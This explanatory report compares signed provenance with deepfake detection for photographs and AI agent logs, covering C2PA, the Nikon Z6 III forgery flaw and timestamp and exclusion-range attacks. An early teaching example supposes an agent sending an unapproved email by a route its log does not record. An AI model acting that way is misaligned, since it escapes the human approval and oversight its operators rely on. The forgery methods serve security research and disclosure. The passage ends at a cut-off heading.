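# Proving Where Content Came From Versus Detecting Fakes Afterwards, in Media and in the Records of AI Agents

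## Two ways to check whether a record is genuine

There are two broad ways to check whether a record of events, such as a photograph, video or computer log, is genuine. The first is provenance, which is a record of where an item came from and what people or software did to it, made at the time and protected against later change. The second is after-the-fact detection, in which a person or program examines the item alone to judge whether it is fake or altered. Both methods began with photographs and other media. The same choice now arises for the records of AI agents, which are programs in which a language model carries out a task by calling tools such as a web browser or an email account.

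### A photograph and an email

In January 2026 the White House posted a doctored picture of a crying activist on the social network X. The Intercept (2026) gave the picture to Gemini, Google's chatbot, which can check for a watermark (a hidden signal) that Google's AI tools place in images they make. Gemini's first answer was that the picture contained markers of Google's AI tools, but in a third test its answer was that Google's AI had not made the picture.

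If the White House had signed the file, anyone could have confirmed that the picture came from the White House, but the signature would not have shown whether the activist cried. A signature made inside the camera, with a signed entry for every later edit, could have shown how the posted picture differed from the original, but only if the editing software supported the scheme.

*Auditable Claims about AI Agents* (Zhao, 2026) gives a comparable case for agents, using records invented for teaching. A firm runs an agent that may read one folder of documents, summarise it and send documents by email. Firm policy requires a person to approve the recipient and the attachment before any email with an attachment leaves the firm. The agent's log for March has a valid signature and lists three such emails, but the mail gateway, a server that every external email must pass through, lists four. Zhao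 offers three explanations: the agent sent the extra email by a route that its log does not cover, its entry went missing from the log, or a person was using the agent's account. No approval on file matches the extra email. Zhao's verdict is "undecidable" until another record, such as the gateway's note of which program connected to it, shows who sent the email.

An examiner without those records could still check the fourth email for anything unusual, such as a new recipient, an odd sending time, or an attachment unrelated to the agent's task. These signs would be reason to look further, but they wouldn't identify the sender.

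### Hashes, signatures and certificates

Signed records rely on the hash, a short string of fixed length, often 256 bits, that a hash function computes from a file of any size. The same file always gives the same hash, and changing one pixel gives a completely different one. For the functions in current use, nobody knows a practical way to build a second file with the same hash. In Zhao's example, the gateway computes the hash of every attachment it delivers. An auditor can then compare it with the hash in the approval to check whether the document that left the firm was the one a person had approved.

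A hash alone does not stop a forger, who can change the file and compute a new hash. A digital signature does, because creating one requires a private key that the signer keeps secret. Anybody may have the public key, which is mathematically linked to the private one. The signer's device computes the hash of the file, combines it with the private key to produce the signature, and attaches the signature to the file. The recipient computes the hash of the received file and uses the public key to check the signature against it. The check succeeds only if the matching private key produced the signature over the same hash.

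The recipient still has to know whose key it is. They can learn this from a certificate, which is a statement, signed by an organisation called a certificate authority, that a public key belongs to a named holder. A higher authority may vouch for the lower one in the same way, and the chain ends at an authority on a list that the recipient has decided to trust. The main standard for signed provenance in media comes from the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity, or C2PA. It uses the same type of certificate that web browsers use to recognise secure sites, but the coalition keeps its own trust list (C2PA, 2025). The signed data that the standard attaches to a file are called Content Credentials, and software called a validator checks them and reports the result.

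Certificates expire after a set period, and an authority can revoke one early, for instance when a thief has copied the private key. A validator therefore has to find out whether the certificate was in force when the signer used it. The signer's own clock can't reliably establish that date, since a thief could set it back. A trusted timestamp comes from an outside party called a time stamp authority, which receives the hash, adds the current time and signs the two together. This shows that the data existed by then. C2PA notes that Content Credentials without a timestamp become invalid once the signing certificate expires. A timestamp can keep them valid after that date. A camera that was offline when it took the picture can obtain its timestamp later, provided the certificate has not yet expired.

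Apple's Reference Image, announced in September 2026 with the iPhone 18 Pro, combines all of these parts in one device. *Will Apple's 'Reference Image' Feature Help Defend Against AI Manipulation?* (Gregory, 2026) describes the process. Each camera sensor generates its own keys on the factory line and never releases the private one, and Apple certifies the public one. In a mode that the user has to switch on, the sensor signs the raw pixels and the earliest possible capture time before the pixels leave the hardware. Soon afterwards, the phone obtains a timestamp that sets the latest possible time. Both limits are needed because an ordinary timestamp gives only the latest date a picture can have, and a ten-year-old photograph can receive a new timestamp today.

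Apple also runs an AI model over the raw data to score how well the data matches the physical characteristics of its sensors. If pictures from one sensor drift too far from what it should produce, Apple can revoke every image from that sensor. So this design relies mainly on a signature that either verifies or does not, but it also uses a probabilistic detector.

### Authentic origin and true content

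A valid signature proves that a particular key signed these exact bytes. A certificate identifies who is supposed to hold the key, and a timestamp gives a date by which the bytes existed. None of these can prove that the scene was real or the caption true. C2PA says that a validator for its standard can report that the provenance data are well formed, free from tampering and signed by someone on the trust list, but does not judge whether they are true. NSA's *Content Credentials* (2025), which the US agency wrote with its Australian, Canadian and British counterparts, similarly describes the data as claims that some entity has verifiably signed.

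In the simplest example, someone displays a fake on a good monitor and photographs it with a signing camera. The key and software are uncompromised, and the signature correctly confirms what light reached the sensor. Gregory points out that Apple's technical paper does not specify whether its fraud analysis checks for this attack, although makers of specialist camera apps have guarded against it for some time.

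Accurate content can also lack proof of origin, as when a witness's phone video carries no signature. Jia, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *Trustworthy synthetic visual media*, consider a newsroom that receives a recompressed video that has passed through several accounts. Part of it may be camera footage, part generated, and the soundtrack may be new, so the question "real or fake" has no single answer. They argue that each method should be judged by the particular claim it can support, and a signed history may be authentic but omit the event in dispute.

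### Scores, thresholds and AUC

A detector takes an item and returns a score, often between 0 and 1, with higher scores for items that look more like the fakes in its training data. Someone must choose a threshold above which the detector flags an item. Two rates describe its performance at that threshold. The true positive rate is the share of fakes it flags, and the false positive rate is the share of genuine items it flags. Lowering the threshold raises both rates, until the detector flags every item, fake or genuine.

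Since each threshold gives a different pair of rates, researchers often summarize them all in a single figure, the AUC. This is the chance that the detector scores a random fake above a random genuine item, so 0.5 is guessing and 1.0 is perfect. Suppose two fake images score 0.9 and 0.6, and two genuine ones score 0.7 and 0.2. The fake scores higher in three of the four possible fake-genuine pairs, so the AUC is 0.75. With a threshold of 0.5, the detector catches both fakes but wrongly flags one genuine image. With a threshold of 0.8, it flags neither genuine image but misses one fake.

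The AUC therefore measures how well a detector ranks items, and a detector can rank them well but still have a badly placed threshold. The AUC also depends on the test material. In benchmark results listed in *A Review of Tools and Technologies to Combat Deepfakes* (Erokhin and Komendantova, 2026), the widely used detector Xception had an average AUC of 0.945 on material from the domain of its training data and 0.772 on other data sets.

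People easily mistake a score for the probability that an item is fake. According to NewsGuard, a company that rates the reliability of news sources, the commercial detector Hive gave a genuine video of Benjamin Netanyahu in a café a 96.9% probability of being AI-generated. Social media users presented the figure as proof that Netanyahu was dead. Other pictures of the same café confirmed that the video was authentic, and a filter or light edit that blurred the background had apparently misled the detector. In October 2026 the British fact-checking charity Full Fact (2026) reported that Google's detector had labelled five images shared by politicians as made or edited with AI, although the people who posted them said they were not. Google updated the tool. The *Newsroom Guide for Authentication and Verification in the AI Age* (2026), from CITP, a technology policy centre at Princeton, advises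 journalists not to treat such tools as definitive classifiers of "real" or "fake".

### What a flag is worth

Even a detector with known and stable error rates can be wrong about most of what it flags. The reason is the base rate, the share of fakes among everything it examines. Bayes' rule gives the chance that a flagged image is fake:

P(fake | flag) = P(fake) × P(flag | fake) ÷ [P(fake) × P(flag | fake) + P(genuine) × P(flag | genuine)]

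Here P(flag | fake) is the true positive rate and P(flag | genuine) is the false positive rate. Suppose a detector catches 90% of fakes and wrongly flags 5% of genuine images, and it is run on 1,000,000 images, 1% of which are fake. It flags 9,000 of the 10,000 fakes and 49,500 of the 990,000 genuine images. About 15% of the 58,500 flagged images are therefore fake.

Catching every fake would raise the share of correct flags only to 17%. Reducing false alarms helps much more. When Jia and colleagues work the same example with a false positive rate of 1%, about 48% of flags are correct. An unflagged image is fairly safe to trust in this example, since only 1,000 of the 941,500 unflagged images, or about 0.1%, are fake. That figure assumes that the fakes are a random sample, so it can become meaningless if a forger tests each image against the detector and publishes only those that pass.

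The problem is worse when the thing sought is rarer, as it usually is in logs. Axelsson (1999), in *The Base-Rate Fallacy and its Implications for the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection*, imagined a small computer network producing 1,000,000 log records a day. Two intrusions a day leave ten records each, so only 20 of the million records come from intrusions. Even if the detector catches all 20, two thirds of its alarms will be right only if it wrongly flags no more than about one harmless record in 100,000. If it wrongly flags one in 1,000, about 2% of its alarms will be right. At the 5% false positive rate of the photograph example, about one alarm in 2,500 will be right. Axelsson expected that if few alarms were true, the person on duty would quickly learn to ignore them all. The traffic figures were assumptions made in the 1990s, but the same arithmetic applies to any log in which attacks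 are rare, including an agent's.

### What a missing signature is worth

The same rule applies to provenance. With the same 1,000,000 images and 10,000 fakes, if no fake carries a valid signature, every validly signed image is genuine in origin, however few people sign. The probability that an unsigned image is fake depends on how many genuine images are also unsigned.

| Genuine images with a signature | Genuine images without one | Chance that an unsigned image is fake |
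|---|---|---|
| 5% | 940,500 | 1.05% |
| 95% | 49,500 | 17% |
| 99% | 9,900 | about 50% |

A missing signature is weak evidence that an image is fake until adoption is nearly universal. At 5% adoption, it raises the chance of a fake only from 1% to 1.05%, while a flag from the mediocre detector above raises it to 15%. At 95% adoption, a missing signature is about as informative as that flag, because treating every unsigned image as suspect is equivalent to running a detector that catches all fakes and has a 5% false positive rate.

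The relevant percentage is the share of genuine images that still have a signature when they reach the viewer. C2PA acknowledges that platforms that do not support Content Credentials routinely remove or corrupt them. If 99% of genuine images had a signature at capture and platforms removed half of those signatures, an unsigned image would have only a 2% chance of being fake.

The NSA and its partners advise that missing provenance should not by itself lower trust, since people may withhold it for privacy or lack the technology. They also expect that wide adoption could lead the public to treat unsigned media as suspect. In the table, even at 99% adoption, distrusting unsigned images would mean distrusting 9,900 genuine ones, and some would come from people with good reason to withhold provenance.

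### From cameras to agents

The parts of the media system have counterparts in agent systems. The camera corresponds to the harness, the software that runs an agent, carries out its tool calls and usually writes its log. Both produce the record and can sign it. The validator corresponds to the auditor, who was not present when the record was made and has to rely on what the camera or harness left behind. A deepfake detector corresponds to behavioural detection, which looks for signs in an agent's actions that something went wrong. One kind, anomaly detection, learns what is normal for an agent and flags departures from it.

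The match is imperfect in two ways. First, a camera records a scene outside itself, while a harness records its own conduct. *Hearsay* (Dai, Yang and colleagues, 2026) is named after the courtroom rule that a party's own account of what it did does not prove it, and the paper points out that a harness's signature over its log shows only that nobody has changed the log since. Second, a photograph stands alone, but a log is supposed to be complete, meaning that it records every event. Integrity means only that the recorded entries are unchanged. Zhao's signed log had integrity but may have been incomplete, and only the gateway revealed the possible gap. The gateway is a second writer, a party outside the agent and its harness that keeps its own record of the same events. Media have no standing equivalent, though the other pictures of Netanyahu's café served much the same purpose.

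Signing and detecting can both be judged on robustness, barriers to adoption and adversarial adaptation, whether the records come from cameras or agents. Robustness is whether a method keeps giving correct results in ordinary use, when software has bugs and files are compressed and edited. Jia and colleagues define a measure called durability for signals attached to media. A durability of 0.9 means that a signal readable at the start is still readable after 90% of the changes a file is likely to undergo on its way to the viewer.

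Barriers to adoption are things that keep a method from being used, such as cost, lost privacy, or the need for many companies to act together. They affect signing more than detection, because someone has to sign a record before any dispute arises, whereas anyone can run a detector on a file that turns up today.

In adversarial adaptation, attackers who know how a check works change their methods to get past it. Erokhin and Komendantova report that attackers can strip the provenance data from a signed media file or try to copy the data onto an unrelated one. To get past detectors, they can compress or filter a fake, or alter it slightly to suppress the traces the detector relies on. Secrecy helps defenders in both cases, but signing needs less of it. The whole method of a signature scheme can be public as long as the private key stays secret, while Apple keeps the workings of its fraud model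 private because publishing them would help attackers get past it.

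## The Nikon Z6 III: a camera that signed images it had not taken

To be reliable, a signing camera must keep its private key secret and sign only the pictures it takes. Nikon's Z6 III failed to meet the second requirement in September 2025, one week after a software update gave it the ability to sign, and the failure did not depend on anyone stealing its key.

### How a camera signs and a validator checks

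The first consumer camera to attach Content Credentials to its pictures was Leica's M11-P in October 2023, according to *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026). Other makers' cameras follow the same outline, because the standard fixes the form of the manifest, the block of signed data attached to the file. C2PA divides a manifest into assertions, a claim and a claim signature. A camera builds one as follows:

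1. It turns the sensor's readings into an image file, usually a JPEG, and computes a hash of the file. The hash leaves out the bytes where the manifest will go, since a manifest cannot contain a hash of itself.
2. It writes the assertions, which are the signer's statements about the picture. The standard lists 20 types and requires two of them. The actions assertion gives what happened to the file, such as "created" or "edited". The hard binding assertion contains the hash and so ties the manifest to this one image. A camera can add others, such as its model, the time and the photographer's name.
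3. It combines the assertions in a claim, which lists each one along with its hash.
4. It signs the claim with its private key.
5. It packs the assertions, claim, signature and certificate into a manifest and embeds the manifest in the file.

One signature protects the claim, the assertions and the image, because the claim contains the hashes of the assertions and one of the assertions contains the hash of the image.

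The key also needs a certificate. To get one, the owner of a Z6 III registers with Nikon Imaging Cloud, the company's online service, applies for the Nikon Authenticity Service and connects the camera, which can then import the certificate. Nikon's *New Setup Menu Item*, a page of the camera's manual, says an outside vendor issues the certificate and Nikon only passes it on.

To check a file, a validator computes the hash of the image and compares it with the one in the hard binding assertion. It then compares each assertion with its hash in the claim, checks the signature on the claim with the public key in the certificate, and follows the chain of certificates to an authority on C2PA's trust list. It also checks the dates. These checks require only the file and the trust list. To find out whether the authority has since revoked the certificate, the validator usually has to query the authority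 over the internet.

Cropping a signed photograph changes its bytes, so the camera's hash no longer matches. Editing software that supports the standard writes a new manifest for the cropped file, with a new hash, a list of actions and its own signature, and keeps the camera's manifest as part of the file's history. The standard calls such earlier material an ingredient. A parent ingredient is the file that the editor opened, a component is a picture placed inside another, and an input is something like the prompt given to an image generator. The software validates each ingredient when adding it and records the result, so a validator can later show the original photograph, the crop and the program that made the crop.

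An editing program can record only what it did to the file it opened, so the whole history depends on the camera's first entry. The writer Michael J. Hußmann, cited in *Photo news*, a column on the German technology site heise, argues that the only chance to document a photograph's creation securely is when the camera saves the file.

### The multiple-exposure flaw

Nikon (2025) added signing to the Z6 III on 27 August 2025 with firmware version 2.00. The feature was mainly for media organisations and creators, who could use it to prove that a picture came from a Nikon camera. Nikon called it a beta version, according to PetaPixel's *Nikon Z6 III's C2PA Functionality Has a Significant Security Vulnerability*, but the public could already use it.

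The photographer Adam Horshack, posting as "snapsy", reported two faults on 3 September in the forum thread *Z6III Firmware 2.00 now available* (2025). The first was that the camera read its certificate's start time as local time, when it was given in Greenwich Mean Time, so a newly certified camera west of Greenwich did not start signing images for hours. That was only a nuisance, but the second fault, which he found later that day, let the camera sign pictures it had not taken.

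The flaw was in the multiple-exposure function, which blends two or more shots into a single JPEG inside the camera. An overlay option lets the photographer use a raw file already on the memory card as the first shot. A raw file holds the sensor's readings before the camera processes them into a picture. The camera accepted any valid Z6 III raw file, including one from a different Z6 III.

Horshack had two of these cameras and had put a certificate on only one. He described his test in Nikon Rumors' *Major vulnerability in Nikon's C2PA feature on the Z6 III* (2025). With the uncertified camera, he photographed a graphic that read "Hacked by Horshack". He then moved the memory card to the certified camera, selected the raw file as the first exposure, and took the second with the lens cap on. He had set the blending mode to "Lighten", which keeps the brighter of the two values at each point:

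result = max(value in the raw file, value in the new shot)

With the lens cap on, the new shot is black, with values near zero, so the result is the picture in the raw file. The certified camera saved this picture as a JPEG and signed it. The signature passed the online validator of the Content Authenticity Initiative, a group that Adobe and others founded to promote signed provenance.

The picture in this test was a photograph from another camera, but on 12 September Horshack showed that no photograph was necessary. He used Google's Gemini to generate a picture of a pug flying an airliner, then wrote software to convert it into a Nikon raw file. The conversion reverses the camera's usual processing. Each point on the sensor sits behind a red, green or blue filter and records only that colour, and the camera later calculates the other two from neighbouring points. Horshack's program reduced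 the finished picture to one colour value per point and compressed the values in Nikon's own format. He used the result to replace the image data in a genuine raw file from the uncertified camera, then repeated the trick with the lens cap.

The signed image of the pug had a purple tint. In Nikon Rumors' *Nikon sent out a new notice*, Horshack said the encoder could handle any colours, but he had not yet had time to write a full colour conversion. He also planned to release the encoder as open-source software, because photographers could use it to make composition grids and borders. That would have given forgers most of the tools they needed for free.

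### Why the cryptography was never broken

Every cryptographic step worked correctly on the forged pictures. The hash matched the JPEG, the signature matched the claim, and the key belonged to the certified camera. But the manifest's account of where the picture came from was false, and no hash or signature can check that. Horshack described the multiple-exposure function as a "soft target", an ordinary feature that let him bypass the cryptography because nobody had hardened it against misuse.

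Nikon had foreseen part of the problem and said in a footnote to its firmware announcement that the camera would not add provenance data to images edited in the camera. A multiple exposure that starts from an old file is in effect such an edit, but the firmware signed it like a new photograph. Under the standard, the camera could have described the composite truthfully by listing the raw file as a component ingredient and recording that the file had no credentials. Anyone who opened the manifest would then have seen that the picture contained unsigned material.

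PetaPixel suggested that Nikon could make the function reject unsigned raw files or stop the camera from signing multiple exposures, an option Horshack had also raised. To reject unsigned files, the camera would have to find and validate credentials stored in a separate file, because C2PA lists camera raw files among the formats that cannot hold an embedded manifest. Leaving multiple exposures unsigned would be simpler, and few news photographers would miss the signatures on them.

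Either change would close this one route, but other functions that let the camera process stored images would need the same scrutiny. *Content Inauthentication*, an article for users of Nikon's Z cameras, blames the company for not having a reliable group of outside beta testers. The heise column proposes that members of the Content Authenticity Initiative check one another's new firmware for such gaps, even if this delays a launch. Horshack found the flaw after only a week with the public version, so outside testing would probably have caught it before release.

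Horshack also doubted that the camera protected its private key well enough. He suspected that it lacked a hardware security module, a chip that makes signatures internally and never releases the key. A copied key would be worse than the multiple-exposure flaw, because a forger could sign pictures without a camera. Horshack did not extract the key, and his demonstrations did not require it.

### Photographing a screen

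Even without this flaw, Horshack could have produced a signed picture of his graphic by photographing his monitor with the certified camera. The overlay method is more useful to a forger because it makes an exact digital copy. A photograph of a screen can show reflections, a slight tilt or the grid of the display, which a careful examiner may notice.

The heise column argues that photographing a screen is not enough to defeat signed provenance, because the signed record can also identify the photographer, the time and the place. Few people will believe a picture of the US president signed by an unknown person in a village, but they have more reason to believe one signed by a well-known agency photographer who was outside the White House. This is a reasonable defence for news agencies, but it relies on the photographer's reputation and does little for an unknown witness. A determined forger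 could also make the recorded time and place match by photographing a monitor at the right location at the right time.

Depth data address the problem more directly, because a street scene has objects at many distances while a monitor is a flat surface close to the lens. The column notes that cameras using C2PA often store autofocus information about the depth of objects, which Sony had recently pointed out. If the camera signs these readings along with the image, an examiner can check whether the depths fit the scene. Depth readings might also have exposed the Nikon forgeries, because those from the certified camera's own exposure would have been taken with the lens cap on.

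Flatness alone does not prove fraud. A genuine photograph of a poster, a painting or a document is also flat, and in a distant landscape everything may be too far away for autofocus to tell the distances apart. Someone has to decide how flat is too flat for a given scene, so the method will produce false alarms and misses, as any detector does. The column cites no tests of how well the method works.

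Signing inside the sensor, as in Apple's Reference Image, should defeat Horshack's method, because a file that someone put on a memory card would lack the sensor's signature. But a photograph of a screen has the physical characteristics of the sensor that took it, so it could pass a test that checks only for those characteristics.

### Suspension and revocation

Nikon says it confirmed the fault on 4 September. It suspended the Authenticity Service the next day, in a notice reprinted in Nikon Rumors' *Nikon temporarily suspended the Nikon Authenticity Service* (2025). According to heise, the company also switched off its online signature checking for all Nikon cameras.

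Suspending the service or even perfectly fixing the firmware could prevent new forgeries, but existing ones would still carry signatures from certified cameras. Horshack had therefore argued that Nikon would probably need to revoke the certificates it had distributed. On 19 September he reported that Nikon had emailed the service's users to say it would revoke every certificate loaded onto a camera between the service's launch and its suspension.

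*Verifying Provenance of Digital Media* (Golaszewski, Krawetz and colleagues, 2026) dates the revocation to November 2025, but the evidence points to September. In the week after the email, PetaPixel's *Nikon Can't Fully Solve the Z6 III's C2PA Problems Alone* reported that Horshack's forgeries failed validation when someone forced the software to check for revocation, so his camera's certificate must already have been revoked. The November date also conflicts with the paper's own timeline. The paper is dated 23 April 2026 and describes tests made "over six months later", which would put the revocation before late October 2025.

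The revocation also affected honest photographers. Nikon warned them by email that the credentials on their pictures were no longer valid and could not serve as proof of provenance. If a signing key is stolen, trusted timestamps can in principle keep earlier signatures valid. They would not have helped here because the flaw was present from the first day of the service.

Nikon promised to announce when the service would resume. Almost a year later, on 25 August 2026, Nikon Rumors' *Nikon Image Space is no more* (2026) noted that the service was still disabled. Nikon released firmware version 2.01 on 14 October. Nikon Rumors' *Nikon Z6III firmware update version 2.01 released* (2026) lists support for more lenses and fixes for exposure and autofocus, but nothing about Content Credentials or the multiple-exposure function.

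In January 2024 Nikon also announced a watermark, developed with the news agency Agence France-Presse, that cameras would add to their pictures and that would still identify a picture after someone had removed its metadata. heise's *Nikon struggles with security problems in photo authentication* reported that Nikon had given no timetable for it. The watermark would not have prevented Horshack's forgeries if the camera had also added it to multiple exposures.

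### What happened to the forged images

The suspension stopped owners from installing new certificates, but cameras that already had one could still sign images. According to PetaPixel, a camera lost its certificate only when it next connected to Nikon Imaging Cloud. A forger could therefore keep the certificate by keeping the camera offline. According to Nikon's manual, an offline camera still displays a revoked certificate as valid.

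So only validators, which Nikon did not control, could stop these pictures from passing as genuine. The C2PA software kit included code to check for revocation, but the available tools did not run the check by default, and the standard makes it optional, partly to protect privacy. Horshack filed a request to make the check the default in c2patool, an open-source validator. He told PetaPixel that Nikon had done everything it could to address the flaw quickly.

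The problem remained in 2026, when Golaszewski and colleagues tested two validators with a picture signed through the Z6 III flaw. C2PA had certified both validators as conforming to its standard. Adobe's Inspect tool reported the signature as valid, while Verifieddit reported it as invalid. Neither showed that the certificate had been revoked, so even a user who got the correct warning would not have learned the reason for it.

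The practical harm was probably small. heise judged that the flaw had probably produced few fake photographs, because hardly anyone was using Content Credentials yet. Horshack had also written on the pug picture itself that his Z6 III had signed it, so his best-known forgery was unlikely to mislead anyone.

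## The 2026 security analysis of the C2PA standard

The Nikon failure began in one camera's firmware, but the forged pictures kept passing as genuine because C2PA's rules let validators skip the revocation check. In April 2026 Golaszewski and colleagues published an analysis of the standard and found several more weaknesses of this kind. They consider C2PA a promising idea but advise against relying on it yet for journalism, financial disclosures or legal evidence.

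Most of the eleven authors work at the University of Maryland, Baltimore County (UMBC), and one, Edward Zieglar, works at the US National Security Agency. Another, Neal Krawetz, has published evaluations of C2PA since 2021 and runs FotoForensics, an online service that analyses photographs, so he has an interest in detection, the rival method. But readers need not rely on his judgement for most of the findings, which follow from the published specification or from the behaviour of validators anyone can use.

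The team examined version 2.2 of the specification, a selection of validators, and version 0.1 of the conformance programme that C2PA uses to certify products. They also tested Google's Pixel 10 phone, which C2PA had certified at its highest assurance level.

### How a formal analysis works

Researchers had already pointed out possible problems with C2PA, but according to UMBC's *Provenance and Authenticity Standards Assessment Working Group*, none had applied formal methods. Formal methods are mathematical techniques for checking whether a protocol (a set of rules for exchanging messages) can fail even when everyone follows it.

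The researcher first writes down what each party sends, receives and checks. In C2PA the main parties are the claim generator (the camera or program that writes and signs the manifest), the time stamp authority and the validator. The model treats the cryptography as perfect. An attacker can read, block, copy and recombine every message, but cannot produce a signature without the private key or find a second file with the same hash.

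The researcher then asks what must have happened if a validator has accepted a manifest. The UMBC team answered such questions with a program called the Cryptographic Protocol Shapes Analyzer, which works backwards from the validator's view to find every essentially different sequence of events that could have produced it. The generator and validator agree on a value if they hold the same one in every sequence. If the value differs in even one, the program has found a possible attack and can list its steps.

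Such a search covers every case the model allows, which testing cannot do, but nothing outside the model. It would have missed Nikon's multiple-exposure flaw, because this type of model is built on the assumption that the camera signs only what it should. For C2PA, Golaszewski and colleagues found that the generator and validator agree on the assertions but not on the trusted timestamp.

### Five security goals

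The team found only two security claims in the specification. They added three goals that they think any provenance system needs.

| Goal | What it requires | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Claim integrity | Validators can detect tampering with the Content Credentials | C2PA |
| Weak file integrity | Validators can detect changes to the file, except in bytes that the signer has excluded from the hash | C2PA |
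| Timestamp agreement | The generator and the validator have the same timestamp | UMBC team |
| Validator consistency | Validators that use the same version and trust lists give the same verdict on a claim | UMBC team |
| Strong file integrity | Validators can detect a change to any part of the file, including metadata outside the manifest | UMBC team |

Golaszewski and colleagues conclude that C2PA meets none of the five. This is harsher than the notice for their February 2026 talk, in which they credited C2PA with making assertions tamper-evident. The two assessments differ because the protection depends on the attacker not having the signing key. An attacker without the key cannot change an assertion unnoticed, as confirmed in the formal model, but one who steals it can sign any assertion. The only defence then is revocation, which validators may ignore.

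Whether C2PA meets its own two goals therefore depends on whether it has to withstand stolen keys. Its security model assumes that attackers do not start out with private keys but may try to get them. Its list of threats also includes forgery with a stolen key, so it is fair to judge the standard by how well it withstands such forgery.

### Timestamps that anyone can replace

A camera signs the claim first and then obtains a trusted timestamp for the signature. Because the timestamp does not exist when the camera signs, version 2.3 of the specification has the camera store it in a part of the manifest that the signature does not cover. Nothing in the signed data refers to the timestamp, so anyone with a copy of the file can delete it, or send the same signature to a timestamp authority again and replace the old timestamp with the new one.

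Suppose a photograph of a bombed building has a signature timestamped 3 March, and a ceasefire begins on 10 March. On 12 March, someone gets a new timestamp for the old signature and posts a copy of the photograph with the new timestamp. Both copies pass validation. The new timestamp is true, since the signature did exist on 12 March, but a viewer who takes it for the date of the photograph will conclude that one side broke the ceasefire.

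C2PA also lets the camera include its own clock time in the signed data. This would not expose a swapped timestamp, because a validator that checks the clock time only tests whether it falls within the certificate's validity period and is no later than the timestamp. When the UMBC team swapped a timestamp, the Content Authenticity Initiative's validator displayed the new date without warning that it might not be the original.

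A forger can use this attack to make a picture look newer but not older, because an honest time stamp authority always gives the present time. The attack also works only until the signer's certificate expires. Backdating a picture would require a time stamp authority's own key. If a thief did get one, revoking the authority's certificate might not help, since C2PA does not require validators to check for that revocation either.

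Golaszewski and colleagues propose putting timestamped statements among the signed assertions. For example, a camera could get a timestamp for the image's hash before it signs the claim, so that replacing the timestamp would invalidate the signature. An offline camera could not do this. An easier improvement would be for validators to report that the signature existed by the timestamp's date, which is all that a timestamp proves.

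### Revocation and the privacy of the viewer

C2PA made the revocation check optional because it can compromise privacy. The validator queries the authority about a specific certificate, which can reveal to an observer which file somebody is examining. That puts some people at risk, such as an activist who checks a banned video in a country that monitors internet traffic.

The older method is a revocation list, in which the authority publishes the serial numbers of all the certificates it has revoked. The validator downloads the whole list and searches it locally, so nobody else learns which certificate it is checking. C2PA forbids generators to use these lists because downloading them takes time and a list may be too large to store in a media file. Golaszewski and colleagues argue that C2PA made two mistakes, because the check is essential to security and the forbidden method protects privacy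 better than the permitted one.

C2PA recommends a compromise called stapling. The camera queries the authority just before signing and stores the authority's signed response in the manifest, so the validator doesn't need to query the authority itself. But the stored response doesn't reflect any later revocation. A thief who uses a copied key before anyone notices the theft can staple a genuine response showing that the certificate is good, and the specification allows the validator to accept the certificate without another query. In Nikon's case, too, the revocation came after the forgeries.

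The privacy argument for skipping the revocation check is also weaker than it looks. *Privacy and security challenges of content provenance and authenticity systems* (McCollum, 2026) reports from the UMBC study that web services that verify uploaded files receive the whole file, its provenance data, the user's internet address and the time. Someone who uploads a picture to such a service discloses much more than a revocation query would. Even a validator that ran on the user's own device contacted a server once a minute during the session. Skipping the query therefore mainly benefits people who validate files on their own computers with software that makes no other connections.

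Signers' privacy is also at risk. One remedy is to give a device a new certificate for every photograph, but McCollum notes that the UMBC team could still link separate pictures to one device by details such as the version of the editing software and the order of the edits. Paquin (2026), in *Privacy for C2PA signers*, suggests stronger methods. An unlinkable signature would let a signer reveal selected attributes without disclosing a full identity, and a zero-knowledge proof would show that a certificate is valid without disclosing the certificate. Either would complicate revocation, because a validator that cannot see which certificate the signer used cannot simply look it up on a list.

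### Bytes that the signature does not protect

The hash in C2PA leaves out certain bytes, called exclusion ranges, and the signer can use these ranges for more than the manifest itself. Google's Pixel 10 Pro puts a photograph's location in one to protect privacy. C2PA products can record exactly where someone made a picture, as World Privacy Forum's *Privacy, Identity and Trust in C2PA* points out, and a photographer may want to delete a home address before publishing. Because the hash does not cover the location, deleting it does not invalidate the signature.

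But a range that lets the owner delete the location also lets anyone replace it. The UMBC team took a photograph with a Pixel 10 Pro and changed the location recorded in the file. Proofmode Verify, a validator that C2PA had certified, did not detect the change and displayed the false location.

Under the specification, this location was never part of the signer's statement. C2PA attributes to the signer only what is in certain signed assertions, not metadata elsewhere in the file, even if the hash covers it. C2PA tells generators to include such metadata in the hash where possible. It also requires validators to issue a notice when a file has additional exclusions, but the notice is only informational and the file still passes. A user who sees a map location beside a successful result has no reason to suspect that the signature does not apply to the location.

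Golaszewski and colleagues propose protecting the entire file and using additional signatures to permit redaction. For instance, if the location had its own signature, the owner could remove the location without affecting the signature on the picture, but nobody could substitute another location unnoticed. C2PA already allows a similar form of redaction, in which an editing program can remove an assertion from an earlier manifest but must declare that it did so.

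Exclusion ranges were still a problem six months later. In October 2026, *How to Hack Time, With C2PA* (Buchanan, 2026) presented a photograph of a lottery ticket with the winning numbers and a trusted timestamp from hours before the draw. The signature and timestamp were genuine, but Buchanan had excluded the picture itself from the hash and painted in the numbers afterwards. None of the verification tools he could find showed anything unusual. The UMBC team had altered a field that Google's software left unprotected, whereas Buchanan acted as a dishonest signer and chose what to leave unprotected.

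Buchanan blames the specification, but the validators seem to be at fault too. Version 2.3 requires a validator to reject a file if the excluded range that holds the manifest contains anything besides the manifest and padding. Under a literal reading of that rule, validators should have rejected the lottery ticket.

Banning exclusions altogether would not work. A PNG image, for example, consists of blocks that each have a checksum, and the software must correct a checksum after embedding the manifest. If the hash covered the checksum, that correction would invalidate the hash. Buchanan proposes that C2PA list the parts that a signer may exclude in each file format and require validators to reject any other exclusion.

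### Validators that disagree

The UMBC team ran the same images through several widely used validators, and the tools sometimes disagreed on whether an image was valid or whether AI had generated it. Two certified validators, for example, disagreed on the Nikon forgery.

Golaszewski and colleagues trace the contradictions partly to the specification's length and its many optional features. A validator has to support only one version, and it may ignore any part of a manifest it does not recognise and process the rest. An older validator could therefore drop a newer type of statement about AI and show the picture without an AI label. The goal of validator consistency allows for differences between tools that follow different versions. But under version 2.2 a manifest did not state its version, so a user could not easily tell whether tools disagreed because they followed different rules or because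 one of them was faulty.

The wording of the results can also mislead. C2PA's *Content Credentials Deployment Guidance* (2026) uses "valid" to mean that the credentials and content are intact, even if the signer is not on C2PA's trust list, and "trusted" to mean that the signer is on the list. A forger who signs a fake with an unlisted certificate may therefore get a "valid" result, which many people would take as an endorsement.

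### The conformance programme

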